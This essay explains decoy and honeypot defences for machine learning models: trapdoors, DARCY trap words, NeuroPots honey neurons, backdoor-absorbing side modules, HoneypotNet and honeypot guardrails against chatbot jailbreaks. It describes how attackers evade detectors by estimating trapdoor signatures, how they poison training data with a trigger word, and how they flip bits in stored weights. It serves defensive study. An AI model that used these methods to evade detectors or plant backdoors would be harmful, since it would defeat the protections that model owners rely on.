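With these changes, the AUC fell to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. An AUC that low means a harmless image nearly always looks more like the trapdoor than an attack does. A defender could flag images that are unusually unlike the trapdoor, but the attacker could respond by stopping once the similarity reached an ordinary level.

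### Finding the signature without being told

The attack described so far needs the trapdoor signature, which the defender keeps secret. Carlini showed that an attacker can estimate it. He makes ordinary adversarial examples, as if he had never heard of trapdoors, runs them through his copy of the model and averages their activations:

estimated signature = average of *g*(*A*(*x*)),

where *A*(*x*) is an ordinary adversarial example made from image *x*. He then repeats the attack with the estimate in place of the real signature.

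This works because ordinary attacks end in the trapdoor. Suppose the signature is (3, 1, 2) and three ordinary attacks produce the activations (6, 2, 3), (2, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 4). Their similarities to the signature are between 0.98 and 0.99. The average of the three activations, about (4.3, 1.3, 3), has a similarity above 0.999 because the differences between them partly cancel out.

A trapdoor that catches ordinary attacks more reliably also lets an informed attacker estimate its signature more accurately. The defender can't avoid this by choosing a more unusual pattern or hiding it better, because the attacker never looks for the pattern. Honeywords are safer in this respect because the honeychecker is separate from the password file, whereas anyone with a trapdoored model has what they need to estimate the signature.

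Carlini also argued more generally that the detector can catch at most half of the attacks if an attacker can make two adversarial examples from the same image, with activations at right angles to each other, and submits one at random. This is true if the detector has one signature per label and a similarity threshold above about 0.71, because no signature can be that similar to both examples. With a lower threshold, or several signatures per label, the detector could catch both.

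### The amended defence

Shan and colleagues added two countermeasures. They planted several trapdoors for each label, so that an attacker would have more to avoid. They also compared only a random sample of the neurons, which the defender could change at any time with almost no effort.

A small example shows why sampling might help. Suppose the signature is (3, 1, 1, 3), the threshold is 0.8, and an attacker has found an image with activations (6, 2, 4, 0).

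| Neurons compared | Similarity to the signature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.72 | Accepted |
| First and second | 1.00 | Flagged |
| Third and fourth | 0.32 | Accepted |

An attacker who gets just below the threshold on the full list can't be sure he'll pass when tested on a sample he doesn't know.

Shan and colleagues tested both countermeasures on handwritten digits, against two versions of Carlini's attack. In the first, the attacker knew the signature and succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defence, and about 40% of the time when the detector compared only 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors had "only a slight effect", because the researchers assumed the attacker knew how many there were.

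In the second version, the attacker had to estimate the signatures. If a label had several trapdoors, he sorted the activations of his ordinary attacks into clusters and treated each cluster as a separate trapdoor. Sampling 5% of the neurons and adding trapdoors reduced his success rate to below 40%. Shan and colleagues attributed some of his failures to estimation errors, which they thought an attacker could probably reduce with more effort.

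They called these results preliminary. Each figure comes from 50 attacks, ten on each of five models, so 40% could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. An attacker who succeeds 40% of the time is still dangerous if he can try again. If his attempts were independent, he would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. He would probably also set off an alert, so the danger would depend largely on how quickly the defender acted on it.

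There was also reason to doubt that random sampling would keep working. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke several earlier defences, assumed an attacker who knows how a defender makes random choices but not the choices themselves. Such an attacker can aim for low similarity to the trapdoor's signature on samples in general, without knowing which sample the defender will use next. Shan and colleagues had found that almost any moderately large sample of neurons is enough to recognise a trapdoor. If the evidence is spread that widely, making the whole list of activations very unlike the signature will probably make most samples unlike it too.

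### The second break

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the defence with random sampling on the object photographs of CIFAR10. They used models that Shan and colleagues had trained and gave each attack a wrong label to aim for, chosen at random. They also attacked three other detectors:

- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activations of the first.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the answers of two related models.
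- A method from steganalysis, the study of hidden messages, looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

The researchers used two attacks. Selective gradient descent switches between the two goals, as Carlini had done. Orthogonal gradient descent also makes each step orthogonal to the other goal's gradient. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the chosen label and the detector did not flag the image. The table shows results for the better of the two attacks, with each pixel allowed to change by at most about 2.5 levels out of 255.

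| Defence | Success that its designers had reported | Success at a 5% false positive rate | Success at a 50% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors with random sampling | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At this limit, trapdoors did worst of the four defences. When pixels could change by 8 levels, every defence failed completely at a 5% false positive rate, and attacks on trapdoors succeeded 92% of the time at a 50% rate. The paper's text puts that last figure above 99.9%, but its table gives 92% and 93%. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, because nobody could run a service that rejected half of all legitimate images.

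The orthogonal steps made a large difference against trapdoors. At the 50% rate and the smaller limit, selective gradient descent succeeded about half as often as the attack with orthogonal steps. But selective gradient descent worked much better against Dense Layer Analysis, so neither attack is best for every defence. Bryniarski and colleagues published the work in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

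The researchers had converted the models from one software framework to another, which might have introduced errors. So they sent their adversarial examples to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the images evaded the original detector.

These results are hard to compare with the 40% that Shan and colleagues reported, because that figure came from tests on handwritten digits, while Bryniarski and colleagues used photographs. It is also unclear whether the version they attacked had several trapdoors for each label. However, Shan and colleagues had found little benefit from those, and random sampling was the countermeasure that had seemed to work.

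The second break also gave the attacker both the model and the detector, whereas Shan and colleagues designed the defence for an attacker who had only the model. But the detector is only a comparison with a signature, which Carlini's method estimates. Replacing the trapdoor would not help for long if the attacker could get a copy of the retrained model and estimate the new signature. The attacks on CIFAR10 took a few minutes on a single graphics processor, so he would need much less time than the defender needs to retrain the model.

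### Why the original tests missed this

By 2020, researchers expected anyone who proposed a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues called these attacks the de facto standard in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. But they also broke thirteen recently published defences whose designers had attempted such tests with attacks that were too weak.

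Besides the removal attacks and the weighted sum, Shan and colleagues had tested trapdoors against attacks that searched in smaller steps and attacks that forced the change to be large enough to miss the trapdoor. Their tests covered many different attacks, but none was as strong as the one Carlini found in an afternoon.

A failed attack is hard to interpret because the defence may work, or the attacker may have chosen a poor weight, stopped too early or made a programming mistake. The designers of a defence have little reason to keep looking for such errors once the results are good. A successful attack is much easier to interpret, because anyone can check that the image fools the model and passes the detector. A test by someone who wants to break the defence is therefore better evidence than a longer list of attacks by its designers.

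Shan and colleagues similarly concluded that papers on defences should include more rigorous attacks aimed at the particular design. They also deserve some credit for sharing their code early and reporting both of Carlini's attacks in their own paper. Carlini, however, thought that when a defence falls to a well-designed use of gradient descent, researchers learn little except that one idea does not work. That seems too harsh here, because his method of estimating the signature would threaten any trap that leads most attacks to the same recognisable place.

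Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence that a leading security conference had accepted although its evaluation code contained a bug. When he changed one line, the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The defence's developers then proposed a new component to stop the attack, as Shan and colleagues had done. Each such repair needs a new test, and a reader who sees only the paper with the repair may not know whether anyone has tested it.

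Later papers do not always mention the attacks that broke trapdoors. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes trapdoors in much the same terms as the original abstract, including the "significant results" against adaptive attacks. Its table lists their best performance as "Rejects Adversarial samples". The survey's account of trapdoors mentions neither Carlini's attack nor the one from 2021, so an engineer who relied on it could choose a defence that attackers had known how to evade for almost four years. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on protecting language models from copying, cites trapdoors as a way to make stolen copies misclassify their inputs, although Shan and colleagues had designed them to detect adversarial examples.

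### Who has a copy of the model?

Both breaks assumed a white-box attacker, who has the model's internal values. How realistic this is depends on how the owner deploys the model. If the owner publishes it, any attacker can download it. If it runs inside a phone, a camera or a car, someone with the device and enough skill may be able to extract it. Only one person has to succeed, since that person can share the copy.

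If the model runs on the owner's servers, outsiders can normally only send it inputs and see its answers. These black-box attackers can't calculate the model's gradients or read its activations directly, but they can use model extraction to build a substitute and make adversarial examples on it, hoping they transfer to the original.

Shan and colleagues tested this on traffic signs with one protected label. The substitute model learned the trapdoor too, so attacks built on it also converged on the trapdoor. For all six attack methods, the detector caught more than 95% of these attacks at a 5% false positive rate. This is the best evidence that trapdoors could still be useful despite the attacks that broke them.

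However, none of those six standard methods tried to avoid a trapdoor. An attacker whose substitute has inherited the trapdoor could use the substitute's activations to estimate the trapdoor's signature, then craft images that avoid it. The estimate would be less accurate than one from the real model, and the images might not transfer to that model. The tests with standard attacks don't show how often this would work. A substitute that copies the trapdoor more faithfully makes an attacker who ignores the trapdoor easier to catch, but it also gives an attacker who tries to avoid it a better model to study.

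A service that openly rejects a suspicious image lets the attacker see which attempts the detector caught, so he can adjust the next one. He learns less if the service returns an ordinary answer and silently alerts the staff, but the owner then has to make sure that nobody acts on that answer. For example, a car must not follow a false speed limit while its manufacturer investigates.

A trapdoor in a model on a private server therefore still gives some protection against attackers who use standard tools or do not know about it. The owner should not count on it if the model leaks. This is weak by Kerckhoffs's standard, because the whole model has to stay secret rather than just a key. The high false positive rate also remains a problem.

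Researchers have continued to plant shortcuts in models, but often for other purposes. Wang et al., in *HoneypotNet*, use them to mark and disrupt stolen copies. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a decoy branch to a network during training to capture any backdoor an attacker has hidden in the data, so that the owner can then remove the branch. The paper reports that this works well, but leaves to future work attackers who optimise their triggers and might be able to avoid the branch.

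## Can decoys expose people who corrupt or copy a model?

Besides altering an image, an attacker can find a phrase that misleads a text classifier, change the numbers a model stores in memory, tamper with its training examples, or copy the model by collecting its answers. Researchers have designed decoys against each of these attacks and called them all honeypots, but the decoys differ in what evidence they give the defender and when.

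Some decoys raise an alert during the attack, as a decoy server does. Others mark what the attacker takes, but the owner of a stolen model learns nothing from the mark until she finds the copy and tests it. One design, which protects a model during training, produces no evidence.

### Trap phrases in text classifiers

A universal trigger is a short phrase that makes a text classifier give a chosen answer whatever text the attacker adds it to. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a film review classifier that labels "this movie is awesome" as positive but "zoning zoombie this movie is awesome" as negative. Two-word triggers reduced one such model's accuracy to below 2%. An attacker who finds one trigger can paste it into thousands of texts, which would be useful to a spammer.

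To find it, he starts with a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and keeps replacing words so as to lower

loss(*S*) = −Σ log *P*(target label | *S* + *x*).

Here *S* is the phrase, and the sum covers many texts *x* that belong to other labels. The phrase has to work on all of them, so the search can end in only a few places. Le and colleagues' defence, DARCY, plants trapdoors there in three steps:

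1. An algorithm selects trap words for each label. It prefers words that already push texts away from the other labels. It also keeps the words for one label close in meaning and those for different labels far apart, so that the trapdoors interfere less with each other.
2. The defender adds these words to some texts from other classes, gives those texts the protected label, and trains the classifier on them along with the ordinary texts. To protect the label "positive", for instance, she might add "queen gambit" to negative reviews and mark them as positive.
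3. She trains a second network to recognise texts with trap words from the output of the classifier's last layer. Simply searching for the words would miss attacks that end on a neighbouring word.

Against attackers who did not know about the defence, the detector had an AUC of 0.99 in most tests and an average false positive rate below 1%. A slightly more careful attacker could get past a single trapdoor by ignoring the 20 best candidates at each step of the search. The detector then caught about half of the attacks or fewer in seven of eight tests, and in the eighth it flagged 80% of the harmless texts. With five trapdoors per label, it caught 85% to 100% of these attacks, with false positive rates from 0.1% to 9.3%.

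Part of this success may not depend on trapdoors. Le and colleagues also tried a defender who attacks her own unaltered model several times and trains a detector on the triggers she finds. This detector did about as well as DARCY against uninformed attackers on three of the four datasets. Against attackers who skipped the best candidates, DARCY had the higher AUC in six of eight tests, tied in one and lost in one. The trapdoors therefore seem to help, but less than a comparison with weaker detectors would suggest.

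An attacker who knows about the trapdoors can use the method Carlini used with images. He runs the ordinary attack, treats the phrases it finds as likely trapdoors, and builds his own detector to test new phrases. This reduced detection almost to zero when each label had one trapdoor, but detection stayed above 98% when each had ten or more. Extra trapdoors had helped Shan and colleagues only slightly, but Le and colleagues found that the search for a phrase kept returning to the same few trapdoors, so the attacker never found the others.

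Their defence still failed against an attacker who had the detector, however many trapdoors it used. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) later broke it more thoroughly. On one type of classifier with five trapdoors, the detector had caught at least 99.5% of the original attacks but caught only 1.7% to 9.2% of the new ones. The paper calls its attack black-box, but the attack uses the detector's outputs. It therefore confirms the weakness that Le and colleagues had found and does not show that an attacker without access to the detector could do the same. Adding more trapdoors was not a practical fix, because 50 of them reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 35%.

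Peng and colleagues also repeated the original attack and got false positive rates from 1.6% to 41.3%, far above the average that Le and colleagues had reported.

DARCY has the same difficulty as trapdoors in image classifiers. Its detector has to judge every submitted text, so most of its alerts are likely to be false when attacks are rare. Trap words also have more plausible legitimate uses than a square of random noise. Someone reviewing the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, for example, has good reason to write "queen" and "gambit". DARCY attracts attackers and can be hard for them to recognise, but it does not really meet the first condition for an informative decoy, which is having no legitimate use.

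### Bait for attackers who flip bits

An attacker can also damage the model itself instead of altering its inputs. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. While the model is running, its weights are stored in the computer's memory as bits. In an attack called rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip, which can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. A cloud customer might use rowhammer against someone else's model running on the same machine.

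Flipping a single bit can change a model's weight by a large amount. In a common 8-bit format, the weight 5 is stored as 00000101, and flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −123. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that flipped 13 of a model's 1.2 billion bits and reduced it to random guessing within 66 seconds. Another version changes the answers for only one class of input, so the owner may not notice for a long time.

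Checking every weight continuously is slow, and guessing where the attacker will strike is unreliable. In three trial attacks on the same model, each with different data, no layer had a bit flipped all three times. Liu and colleagues therefore made certain weights more attractive to the attacker and checked only those.

The attacker looks for the weights with the largest gradients, because changing them does the most damage. For a weight *w*, the gradient of the loss *L* is

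∂*L*/∂*w* = *o* × *δ*,

where *o* is the activation of the neuron that the weight leads from, and *δ* measures how much the receiving neuron affects the loss. The defender picks a few "honey neurons" and multiplies their activations by a factor γ, usually 2. She then divides the weights leading out of them by γ, so the rest of the network receives the same values as before.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 8, so it passes on 3 × 8 = 24. Turning it into a honey neuron doubles the activation to 6 and halves the weight to 4, so it still passes on 24. If an attacker flips the first bit of the weight, which subtracts 128, the ordinary neuron passes on 3 × (−120) = −360, while the honey neuron passes on 6 × (−124) = −744. The flip changes the honey neuron's output by twice as much, so an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible with few flips will tend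 to choose it. The method lowers accuracy slightly, partly because the computer has to round the divided weights to whole numbers, but the loss was at most about two percentage points.

To detect tampering, the defender records the sum of each small group of honey weights before deploying the model. A program recalculates these sums while the model runs. If a sum has changed, the program raises an alert and replaces that group with a copy from protected memory.

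Liu and colleagues tested this on five image models and one speech model. They counted a model as repaired if its accuracy returned to within three percentage points of the original.

| Attacker's method | Attacks detected | Models repaired, average |
|---|---|---|
| Damages all answers | 100% | 90% |
| Damages the answers for one class | 100% | 90% |
| Damages all answers, but can flip only one bit per page of memory | 100% | 85% |
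| As above, but avoids the weights with the largest 2% of gradients | 100% | 76% |
| As above, but avoids the most active 5% of neurons | 100% | 75% |
| As above, but strikes only the most active 5% of neurons | 100% | 82% |
| As above, but rehearses 50 times and avoids the neurons that those attacks hit most often | 100% | 81% |

Repair is harder than detection because one flip in a honey weight is enough to trigger an alert, but restoring the honey weights leaves flips elsewhere in place. However, the attacker usually chooses the most damaging flips first, and these are the most likely to hit honey weights. In one example, 10 of the 13 flips hit honey neurons, including the first three. The attack had reduced accuracy to 10.65%, and restoring only the honey weights raised it to 90.31%.

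Liu and colleagues also measured how much the bait contributed. On one model, a defender who monitored neurons at random had to watch at least half of them to detect 90% of attacks, which added 1.82 milliseconds to a calculation that normally took 1.13 milliseconds. With honey neurons, the defender watched 2.8% of the neurons, added 0.11 milliseconds and detected every attack. Unaltered neurons that were already highly active trapped far fewer flips than honey neurons did. These comparisons, which few studies of decoys include, make it hard to attribute the result to monitoring alone.

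NeuroPots is the closest of the four designs to an ordinary honeypot, although its honey neurons take part in every calculation. Nobody has a legitimate reason to change their weights while the model is running, so a change sets off the alarm. No input alters the weights, so the system avoids the false alarms that trouble detectors of suspicious images or texts. A random memory fault could still trigger an alert, but the owner would want to repair that too.

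NeuroPots covers less of a model than its detection rates suggest. *Crossfire* (2025) notes that it does not detect changes outside the honey neurons, so it can't certify that a repaired model is back in its original state. A simple sum also misses changes that cancel out, such as +64 and −64 in the same group. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) suggests combining honey neurons with a model trained to tolerate damaged weights, which needed 60–80% fewer honey neurons for the same protection.

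The bait also works only on attackers who follow gradients. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers who do not know the weights. They cannot compute the gradients that lead other attackers to the honey neurons, so there is less reason to expect their bit flips to land there.

An attacker who knows where the honey neurons are can avoid them all. For this case, Liu and colleagues turned more of the sensitive neurons into honey neurons and made other sensitive neurons less sensitive, using the same method with γ below 1. An attacker who avoided both groups had to work with neurons that hardly mattered. The decoys no longer caught him, but they made the attack slower and more laborious. On one model, he needed 243 flips instead of 14.

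As with trapdoors, the people who designed the defence also designed the attacks. Their informed attackers had the model's weights but had to use activations or rehearsals to guess where the honey neurons were. If someone found a better way to guess, the 100% detection rate would no longer apply. Until outsiders have tried as hard to break this defence as Carlini did with trapdoors, it is reasonable to treat that figure as a result about seven particular attacks.

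### A side module that absorbs a backdoor

Companies often fine-tune a language model that somebody else trained, which means they continue its training on their own examples. An attacker who can tamper with a few of those examples can install a backdoor. For instance, the attacker might add the meaningless word "bb" to 5% of a set of film reviews and label those reviews positive, so that the finished model classifies any review containing "bb" as positive.

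In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) noticed that a model can learn such a backdoor more easily than the real task. The early layers of a language model mostly represent words, phrases and grammar, and the later ones more of the meaning. The early layers are enough to spot "bb", but judging a review requires the later ones too. They therefore attached a small classifier, which they call a honeypot, to the first layer and let it learn the backdoor so that the main model would not.

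The small classifier gets a head start of one pass through the training data. It also uses a special loss,

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*,

where *p* is the probability it gives to the label in the training data and *q* is 0.5. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on the training by *p*^*q*. An example with *p* = 0.81 has a multiplier of 0.9, and one with *p* = 0.04 has a multiplier of 0.2. The classifier therefore concentrates on whatever it already finds easy, which at this depth is mostly the poisoned examples.

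For each example, the training program then calculates

*W* = (small classifier's loss on the example) / (main model's recent average loss).

If *W* is below 0.1, the main model is not trained on the example. Suppose the main model's average loss is 0.7. A review with "bb" might give the small classifier a loss of 0.02, so *W* is about 0.03 and the main model skips it. An ordinary review with a loss of 0.6 gives a *W* of about 0.86, so the main model learns from it. After training, the owner removes the small classifier.

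The table shows how often the trigger still worked on a model that judges film reviews. For earlier methods, it gives the best result for each trigger among the five that Tang and colleagues tested.

| Trigger | No defence | Best earlier method | With the side module |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningless word | 100% | 16% | 7% |
| An unrelated sentence | 100% | 52% | 8% |
| Text rewritten in the style of the Bible | 100% | 61% | 21% |
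| An unusual sentence structure | 100% | 59% | 23% |

Accuracy on clean reviews fell by 0.8 to 2 percentage points, to about 93%. Such a model gets about 7% of reviews wrong even without an attack, so the backdoors in the first two rows had practically disappeared. Changes of style and structure are harder to detect from the early layers, and about a fifth of the attacks that used them still succeeded. On a dataset of offensive messages, up to 30% did.

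Tang and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to make the backdoor harder to learn. The attackers poisoned fewer examples, left the correct label on half of them, or used only part of the trigger during training. A combination of all three succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 91% without the defence. These triggers all depended on wording, but an attacker could choose one that depends on meaning, such as any review that compares a film unfavourably with its sequel. If the early layers could not recognise that trigger, the small classifier would not easily learn the backdoor, and the main model might learn it instead.

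The threshold is another weak point. When the researchers lowered it from 0.1 to 0.05, the attack with the meaningless word succeeded 35% of the time instead of 7%. When they raised it to 0.4, accuracy on clean reviews fell to about 84%, because the main model was learning from too few clean examples. A defender who does not know what triggers to expect, or whether there are any, cannot properly test a threshold before choosing it.

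This module seems more like a filter than a honeypot. The attacker has finished his work before training begins, so he never comes into contact with the module, and it doesn't have to fool him. It attracts the training process instead, and nobody receives an alert when it catches something. The owner could get evidence by listing the examples that the main model did not learn from and checking who supplied them, but Tang and colleagues use the values of *W* only to steer the training.

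### Marking a stolen copy

Wang et al. designed HoneypotNet to defend against model extraction. It changes an image classifier's answers so that a copy trained on them will contain a backdoor.

The owner can't control which images the thief sends, and the thief won't put a trigger on them. HoneypotNet addresses this with a kind of adversarial pattern that can mislead a classifier when added to almost any image. Image classifiers tend to be vulnerable to such patterns even if nobody planted them, so the owner doesn't need to insert a trigger into the thief's images. She can try to adjust her answers so that a model trained on them becomes vulnerable to a particular pattern she knows.

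She replaces only the last layer of her classifier and trains the new layer by repeating three steps 30 times:

1. She imitates the thief by training a small model on the answers that her classifier currently gives.
2. She searches for the pattern, a small square in a fixed position, that most reliably makes this imitation copy output a chosen class.
3. She adjusts the last layer to reduce

   ℓ(*H*(*x*), *F*(*x*)) + ℓ(*H*(*x* + *δ*), *y*ₜ).

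Here *F* is the original classifier, *H* is the version with the new layer, *δ* is the pattern and *y*ₜ is the chosen class. As in the formula for trapdoors, the first part preserves the normal answers and the second links the pattern to one label. The owner needs neither the original training data nor the images that a thief might use. Wang et al. used 5,000 pictures from an unrelated collection.

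If the owner later suspects that a rival's classifier is a copy, she puts the pattern on images from other classes and submits them. The suggested rule is to treat the rival's model as a copy if it gives the chosen class for more than, say, 10% of them. In tests, thieves copied four classifiers with 30,000 queries each, using five methods. The copies gave the chosen class for between 52% and 93% of the marked images, compared with about 2% or less for copies of unprotected classifiers. The mark also appeared when the thief used a different type of network from the owner's, and even when he kept only the most likely label from each answer, which carries much less information than the full list of probabilities.

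HoneypotNet does not prevent the theft. The thief of one protected classifier got a copy with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for a copy of the unprotected version. The small difference helps to hide the mark, but it also means that the thief has a working copy. Wang et al. propose that the owner could use the pattern to make the copy fail, and expect this to deter thieves. However, sabotaging a system that somebody else operates may be unlawful, and it could harm the thief's customers, who may know nothing about the theft.

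The mark is evidence of copying only if it is rare in models that weren't copied, and the tests leave some doubt about this. A threshold of 10% is too low for a classifier with ten classes, because a model that guessed at random would exceed it about half the time. The threshold could easily be raised, since the real copies scored above 50%. A more serious problem is that nearly every image classifier is vulnerable to some pattern of this kind. A dishonest owner could search for one that works on a competitor's independent model and then claim to have planted it. An honest owner could rule this out by depositing her pattern with a notary before the dispute begins.

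The owner also has to keep the pattern secret, since her own classifier learns to respond to it. Wang et al. claim that the method adds no security risk for the original model. But in one of their tests, the pattern's effectiveness against the original jumped when the square was more than 6 pixels wide. Anyone who learned the pattern could then use it against the owner's paying customers.

A thief might look for the backdoor and try to remove it. Wang et al. tried two general tools, one that searches for backdoors and one that deletes suspicious neurons, and neither removed it. They did not test the obvious countermeasure, in which a thief who knows how HoneypotNet works trains his copy to resist patterns that affect every image. After what happened to trapdoors, two failed attempts with standard tools are weak evidence that the backdoor would survive.

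HoneypotNet meets only some of the four conditions for a honeypot. No ordinary picture contains the pattern, and a thief cannot easily see that the answers are different. But the mark doesn't attract the thief, who takes it along with everything else, and the owner has nothing to watch until a suspicious model appears. Like the map-makers' nonexistent towns, the mark is meant to show the source of a copy, in this case which other model a model learned from. Copyright traps apply the same idea to training text to show which documents a model learned from. An author hides an invented sentence in a document and later tests whether a language model predicts it better than similar sentences that were never published.

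### Copying a language model through its API

As of 2026, the most valuable models that outsiders can copy this way are language models. Their developers sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send requests and receive answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers commonly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also distill a developer's model using answers bought through the API, though this usually breaches the terms of service.

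HoneypotNet doesn't transfer easily to this case, and its success with image classifiers is weak evidence that a similar mark would work on a chatbot. Wang et al. tested it on classifiers that had at most a few hundred classes and returned a probability for each one, whereas a chatbot usually returns only text. A chatbot's input also has no fixed corner in which to put a pattern, and a competitor can rewrite the answers, discard unusual ones or mix them with those of several other models before training.

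An alarm during the copying would be more useful than a mark discovered months later. But Wang et al. assume that the owner cannot distinguish a thief's queries from those of legitimate users, which is plausible at least for an API where some honest companies also send millions of requests. The owner must then give everyone the same marked answers. If the mark were an invented fact, like a town that does not exist, the owner would be misleading paying customers to catch a few thieves.

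A mark could be harmless if it consisted of choices that make no difference to the customer. Suppose the owner picks 20 common questions that each have two equally good answers, such as which of two standard examples to use when explaining inflation. She tosses a coin for each and trains her model to prefer the answer that the coin selects. An independent model will have preferences of its own, but they cannot depend on her coins, so it has a 50% chance of matching each one. The chance that it matches all 20 is

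(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000.

A copy may pick up the preferences imperfectly, but the chance of matching at least 18 of the 20 by coincidence is still only about 1 in 5,000. The owner can therefore calculate the risk of accusing an innocent developer, which is much harder with a pattern found by searching. The calculation is valid only if she records the questions and choices beforehand and does not keep trying new sets until one matches.

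Even a perfect match would not prove that the developer had used the API. People publish chatbot answers on websites, in forums and in computer code, and a model could pick up the owner's preferences if its developer collected that text as training data. The owner of a language model would therefore need other evidence, such as records of accounts that had sent unusually large or systematic sets of questions. This is less of a problem for an image classifier, because hardly anybody publishes long lists of its probabilities.

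She could try to identify those accounts by giving each one a different set of choices, much as Spitzner's imaginary company gave each executive a different password. Twenty choices between two answers allow about a million different codes. But a competitor who collected answers through thousands of accounts would mix thousands of codes together, and the copy might show no trace of any single one. A mark shared by all accounts would survive this mixing better, although it could not show which accounts the answers came from.

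## Can a chatbot use bait to expose people who try to jailbreak it?

A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot uses the same interface as everyone else, and their first few messages may be innocent. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker who wants a defamatory article about an American president begins by asking whether politicians should be accountable for their actions. The paper's system estimated the chance that the user was malicious at 9% after the first message, 34% after the second and 55% after the third. A chatbot that acts on the first message will wrongly suspect many people who are interested in politics, but if it waits until it is certain, it may already have helped the attacker.

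Refusing to answer has a drawback too. Many attackers use programs that write a prompt, read the reply, revise the prompt and try again. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that a plain refusal helps such a program by showing which wording failed.

Some researchers have proposed that a chatbot answer suspected attackers with bait, either to make them reveal what they want or to waste their time. Cheswick did much the same when he imitated a computer to deceive Berferd, but he already knew that Berferd was an intruder.

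### Bait questions

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, described a chatbot that asks suspicious users leading questions. It works as follows:

1. The system assigns the user's message to one of thirteen sensitive subjects, such as malware or violent crime, and to a stage of activity, such as creating something or spreading it.
2. A bait model writes a follow-up question. This is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned on pairs of user messages and bait questions. The question should sound like progress to an attacker but contain no steps, quantities or sources.
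3. A filter checks the main chatbot's answer and rewrites any part that someone could use to do harm, while keeping to the subject.
4. The user sees the answer and the question. Another language model, the judge, then reads the user's next message for signs of dangerous intent.

For example, if someone asks about the history of door locks, the chatbot might give a short history and ask whether he has a particular lock in mind. A burglar might name the one on his neighbour's door.

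Wu and colleagues tested the system on MHJ, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, using an automated attack method called ActorAttack. GPT-4o's own defence stopped 19.96% of the attacks, and the full system stopped 98.05%. They describe the work as a very simple preprint and promise larger tests.

Their main measure is

defence efficacy rate = (attacks blocked + harmless requests allowed) / all requests.

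MHJ contains no harmless requests, so a system that blocked every message would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore does not support the abstract's claim that the system preserves ordinary users' experience. Wu and colleagues also did not test the filter without the bait. A filter that removes usable detail from every answer might stop most attacks even if nobody replied to the questions.

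They scored the bait itself in two ways. The attractiveness score, *A*, is 0 if the user follows the bait and 1 if he ignores it, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. The feasibility score, *F*, is 0 if the chatbot's message is safe and 1 if somebody could use it to cause harm. The system scored 0.0818 and 0.0750, so both results are good. But the proposed formula for combining them is

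HUS = 2*AF* / (*A* + *F*),

where HUS stands for Honeypot Utility Score. This is a harmonic mean, which suits two qualities that should both be high. Suppose every attacker follows the bait, so *A* is 0, but the message contains complete instructions for a crime, so *F* is 1. The combined score is 0, the same as for nearly harmless bait with an *F* of 0.1. Reversing only the scale of *A* would not help, because the score would still rise with the danger of the message. Replacing *A* with 1 − *A* and *F* with 1 − *F* would solve the problem, and the system would then score about 0.92 out of 1.

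### HoneyTrap

HoneyTrap goes further and tries to keep the attacker busy. It divides the work between four agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

- The Threat Interceptor delays the reply and gives a vague answer.
- The Misdirection Controller writes replies that look like progress towards a jailbreak but contain nothing usable.
- The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and reports on the attacker's methods.
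- The System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' work and adjusts how far the deception goes.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 hostile conversations of 3 to 10 messages, using seven strategies such as role play and gradual changes of topic, and assembled 100 harmless conversations of the same length. They compared HoneyTrap with four earlier defences, all of which add safety instructions or other wording to the prompt. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model scored any reply at least 4 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. A conversation counted as misleading if any reply scored exactly 2.

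According to its paper, HoneyTrap reduced attack success by an average of 68.77% compared with the earlier defences. The paper's averages do not quite match its results for the separate strategies, so the table below gives totals of those results instead.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 100, best earlier defence | Successful attacks out of 100, HoneyTrap | Misleading conversations out of 100, highest earlier defence | Misleading conversations out of 100, HoneyTrap |
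|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23 | 12 | 28 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 30 | 67 |

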